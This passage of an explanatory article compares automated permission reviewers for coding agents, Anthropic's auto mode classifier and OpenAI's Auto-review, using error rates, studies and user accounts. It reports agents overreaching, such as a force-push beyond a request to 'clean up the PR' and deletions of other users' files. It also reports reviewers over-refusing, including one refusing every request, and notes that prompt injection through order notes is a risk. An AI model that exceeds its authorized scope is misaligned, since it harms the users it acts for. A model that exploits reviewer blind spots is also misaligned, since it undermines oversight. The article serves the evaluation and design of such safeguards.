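The 17% is 9 of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. The classifier might do better or worse on those.

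Dangerous calls are rare, so most blocks are mistakes even at a false positive rate of 0.4%. If 10 of 10,000 calls were dangerous, the classifier would block about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be needless. An agent that makes 200 harmless calls has about a 55% chance of at least one needless block. Auto mode therefore lets the agent continue after a refusal, and a needless block usually leads to one retry.

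### Vague consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The agent then tried a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code and went beyond what the user had asked for. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording it found did more harm than good.

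The shop has the same problem when a customer writes "please sort out my orders". A reviewer could correctly recognize that a €250 refund is a serious step and still treat the customer's message as permission for it.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured how much such gaps matter. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many requests left out a restriction. One asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose, although the benchmark's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own.

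During these runs, the three reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions, meaning those that went beyond the answer key. They also blocked many permitted actions. Codex blocked 7% of the forbidden actions and 10% of the permitted ones. No reviewer showed a statistically significant difference between the rates at which it blocked the two kinds of action.

The reviewer had no way to know the restriction for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, because it appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool result. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the scope (for example, only files owned by the user) and resubmitted the same actions.

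| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Each product reviewed its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 forbidden actions, so the table isn't a ranking of the products. The added sentences came from the answer key. Real users would probably describe the scope less completely and benefit less.

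Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't make up for the missing sentence. Codex and Qwen Code missed as many forbidden actions as before, or slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage of review, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. Its needless blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

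Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran the full tasks with the added sentences, no agent proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. An agent could also learn the scope by asking "Only your own files?" before it starts, but auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them. An operator who turns on auto mode should therefore write the scope into the instructions or tell the agent to ask.

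### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's reviewer has a smaller job because Codex normally works in a sandbox. There it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands, but it can't reach the network. If it needs to do anything else, it requests permission, and a separate agent decides. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrated this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

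```
10,000 actions
   9,280  stayed inside the sandbox, with no review
     720  needed approval
            713  approved by the reviewer
              7  refused
                   4  the agent found a safer way
                   3  the agent stopped and asked the user
```

Only three of the 720 requests interrupted someone, whereas all of them would have with manual approval. Most of the 10,000 actions never needed approval because the sandbox already limited the damage they could do.

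By contrast, OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer whose input includes the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts itself. When reviewing the shop's refund, it could discover that two orders fit the request, but it could also read a malicious order note.

Auto-review interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse.

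In synthetic test cases from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer caught 90.3% of dangerous actions involving overreach and 99.3% of those involving three kinds of prompt injection. The injection figure fell to 90.2% when the tests included further kinds, such as destructive deletions, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block. On the hard version of MonitoringBench, another test set, the reviewer caught 96.1% of dangerous actions.

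A recall of 90.3% means the reviewer missed 9.7% of overreaching actions. This is hard to compare with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI invented or altered its cases, while Anthropic's came from real sessions, where an overreaching action can look much more like ordinary work. The MonitoringBench figure comes from even more lenient scoring, which gives the reviewer credit for a run if it refuses any one of its actions.

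The false alarm rates aren't comparable either. Auto-review refused 0.9% of a sample of requests to leave the sandbox, and auto mode blocked 0.4% of a sample of Claude Code calls. Requests to leave the sandbox are riskier than calls in general. OpenAI also used people's past approvals as its standard for what should pass, and people approve many things they shouldn't, so some of the 0.9% may have been correct refusals. Comparing the two reviewers would require running both on the same actions with the same labels.

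Both companies' adversarial tests found dangerous actions that their reviewers approved, and neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee of safety.

A sandbox would help the shop less than it helps a programmer, because a refund only works if it reaches the payment system. Codex sends calls to connected tools for review if their labels or the user's settings require approval. If a payment company wrongly labelled `issue_refund` as read-only and the settings didn't correct this, the refund might go through without review.

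### Harm in real sessions

Error rates on test sets don't show whether auto mode reduces harm in use. Anthropic's evidence on this question comes from comparing flagged sessions, in which serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with auto mode (2.4%). The gap appeared at every severity level the company tested.

Differences in flagging alone could produce such a gap. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 10 in each contained serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions that contained such harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions if those sessions ran longer and contained more to flag, or if the systems flagged dangerous attempts that the classifier had already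 blocked.

Some users choose the mode to suit the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode when working on production systems and checks each call by hand. Another engineer, at the self-driving technology company Nuro, does the same before Claude sends code reviews to colleagues. If many users do this, manual sessions contain more of the work that can cause serious harm, so their rate would be higher even if people and the classifier reviewed equally well.

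Session length could also bias the result against auto mode, because an agent that takes more actions in a session has more chances to do harm. The difference per action may therefore be larger than the difference per session. Anthropic examined only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Auto mode users at the time had chosen it themselves, so they may have been more experienced or careful than other users.

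Anthropic could run a better test using the change of default on 14 August. It could compare the rate of serious harm per 1,000 sessions of any kind before and after that date among users who had never set a preference, adjusting for changes in the models. These users wouldn't have chosen the mode themselves, and the number of flagged sessions wouldn't affect the result. The existing figures are consistent with the classifier being safer than manual approval, but they can't show how much safer.

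### Detailed work records and false alarms

People often accept an agent's wrong answer because its account of the work looks reasonable. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such accounts also mislead model reviewers and found that some models became too suspicious.

Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and a faulty one that broke a single criterion. The models' input always included the customer review that exposed the fault. The researchers gave the models either no account of how the recommending assistant had worked or one of three accounts: a four-step summary, a check of every criterion, or the same check with an added claim to have verified the criterion most at issue. Every account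 supported the recommendation, even when the recommendation was faulty.

The models caught at least 99% of the faulty recommendations on average with every kind of account, but the number of correct recommendations they rejected varied by account.

| Reviewer | Correct work rejected, no account | Correct work rejected, most elaborate account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
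| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% |
| Average of all five | 39% | 60% |

The increases for the two Claude models were small enough to be chance.

A reviewer can reject more correct work because it has become worse at telling good from bad, or because it needs less doubt to reject something. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of formulas:

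d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of faulty work that the reviewer rejects, and F is the share of correct work it rejects. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve (z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1). A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling faulty work from correct work, and a lower c means it rejects work more readily. d′ rose from 2.42 with no account to 2.68 with the most elaborate one, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The reviewers distinguished good work from bad about as well as before, but they rejected correct work far more often.

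The way the researchers displayed the evidence was part of the cause. In the table's results, the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, and about 60% of the needless rejections cited this. Adding the name removed that complaint and, with the most elaborate account, reduced Qwen's rejections from 96% to 65%. But the three models with downloadable weights still rejected more correct work as the accounts grew more detailed. Some rejected a recommendation because no customer review confirmed one of the criteria. Confidence scores wouldn't help an operator find these mistakes, because Qwen's averaged 94.4 out of 100 for wrong rejections and 94.9 for correct acceptances.

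If half of 1,000 recommendations were faulty, detailed accounts would lead the reviewer to make about 105 more needless rejections and catch about seven more faults. If only 10 were faulty, as might happen in ordinary work, the reviewer would make about 208 more needless rejections and catch one more fault for every seven batches of 1,000.

These results support Anthropic's decision to remove the agent's explanations, but for a different reason. Anthropic's test set contained only dangerous actions, so its classifier must have missed more of them when it received the agent's messages and tool results. The reviewers in Chen and colleagues' study always had the evidence that exposed a fault. Perhaps explanations make a reviewer more lenient when it can't check them and stricter when it can, but neither experiment tested this. Chen and colleagues' study covered only restaurant recommendations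 and no OpenAI model, so an operator who uses Auto-review should test it with and without the agent's messages.

By the same formulas, adding auto mode's second stage raises d′ from about 2.9 to 3.6 and c from about −0.1 to 0.8. If the first stage alone were made lenient enough to block only 0.4% of harmless calls, it would miss about 41% of overreaching actions, compared with 17% for the two stages together. The second stage's slower reasoning therefore makes the reviewer better at telling overreaching actions from harmless calls, as well as more lenient. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different sets of calls, one of which has only 52.

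### Versions and defaults up to December 2026

Auto mode went from an experiment to the usual setting in less than a year. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it began as a research preview on the Team plan. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending this to most of its other Claude apps. By December, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in Claude Code 2.1.283 or later started in auto mode on every plan, according to the current edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users and administrators can still set a different default.

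The reviewer has changed too. Willison noted on launch day, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 even if the user had chosen another model for the main work. By September it normally ran on Sonnet 5, and its input included the project's CLAUDE.md file, where teams keep standing instructions for Claude. The error rates from March are for the older version.

In March, the software ended a session running without a user present once the classifier had refused too many calls. By September, it only blocked the refused action and let the agent carry on.

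### Control over the reviewer

A model reviewer lets people leave an agent alone for much longer. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. One of Nuro's agents ran from 10 pm to 5 am and produced three sets of code changes. A Nuro engineer wanted such a reviewer before auto mode existed, and had begun to build one that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they don't show how often it goes wrong. But many users had already switched off all checks, and for them even an imperfect reviewer is an improvement.

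One objection is that the reviewer's decisions vary. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer the same 24 forbidden actions three times, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. Code that compares a refund with a €50 limit gives the same answer every time. A reviewer that approves a dangerous call today might reject the same call tomorrow, which makes its mistakes hard to reproduce and fix.

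Users may also know little about what the reviewer did. Approved calls run without a prompt. Refused calls appear in a list, but Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that most refusals now give only the reason "Blocked by classifier", because the classifier scores severity instead of writing an explanation. The agent and the user then have to guess what was wrong. If another safety check stops the classifier from returning a result, Claude Code blocks the call and leaves it off the list.

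Users have only partial control over the reviewer. Michael and Roesner found that once turned on, Codex's reviewer covered every tool in the session. Claude Code users can leave auto mode with a keystroke and add several kinds of rules, some of which depend on the classifier's judgment, but they can't choose the classifier's model or change the limits of three and 20 refusals. Administrators can disable auto mode for a whole organisation.

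| Kind of rule | What enforces it | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule | Ordinary code, before the classifier | Nothing the user says in the conversation |
| Ask rule | Ordinary code, which prompts the user | The user's answer to the prompt |
| Hard deny, written as a sentence | The classifier | Nothing, if the classifier applies it correctly |
| Soft deny, written as a sentence | The classifier | A specific request from the user, or an exception in the settings |
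| "Don't push until I review", said in the conversation | The classifier | A later message from the user, or the loss of the original message |

In long sessions, Claude Code shortens old parts of the conversation to make room. If that removes the message in which the user stated a restriction, the classifier no longer has the restriction. A developer's own exception can also override a soft deny set by the company.

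Ask and deny rules avoid these problems for actions the operator can name in advance. Nuro's engineers forbid especially destructive deletions outright. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. The shop's permission policy already handles refunds with exact rules. An automated reviewer would then decide only the calls that no exact rule covers, such as an unusually worded email to a customer.
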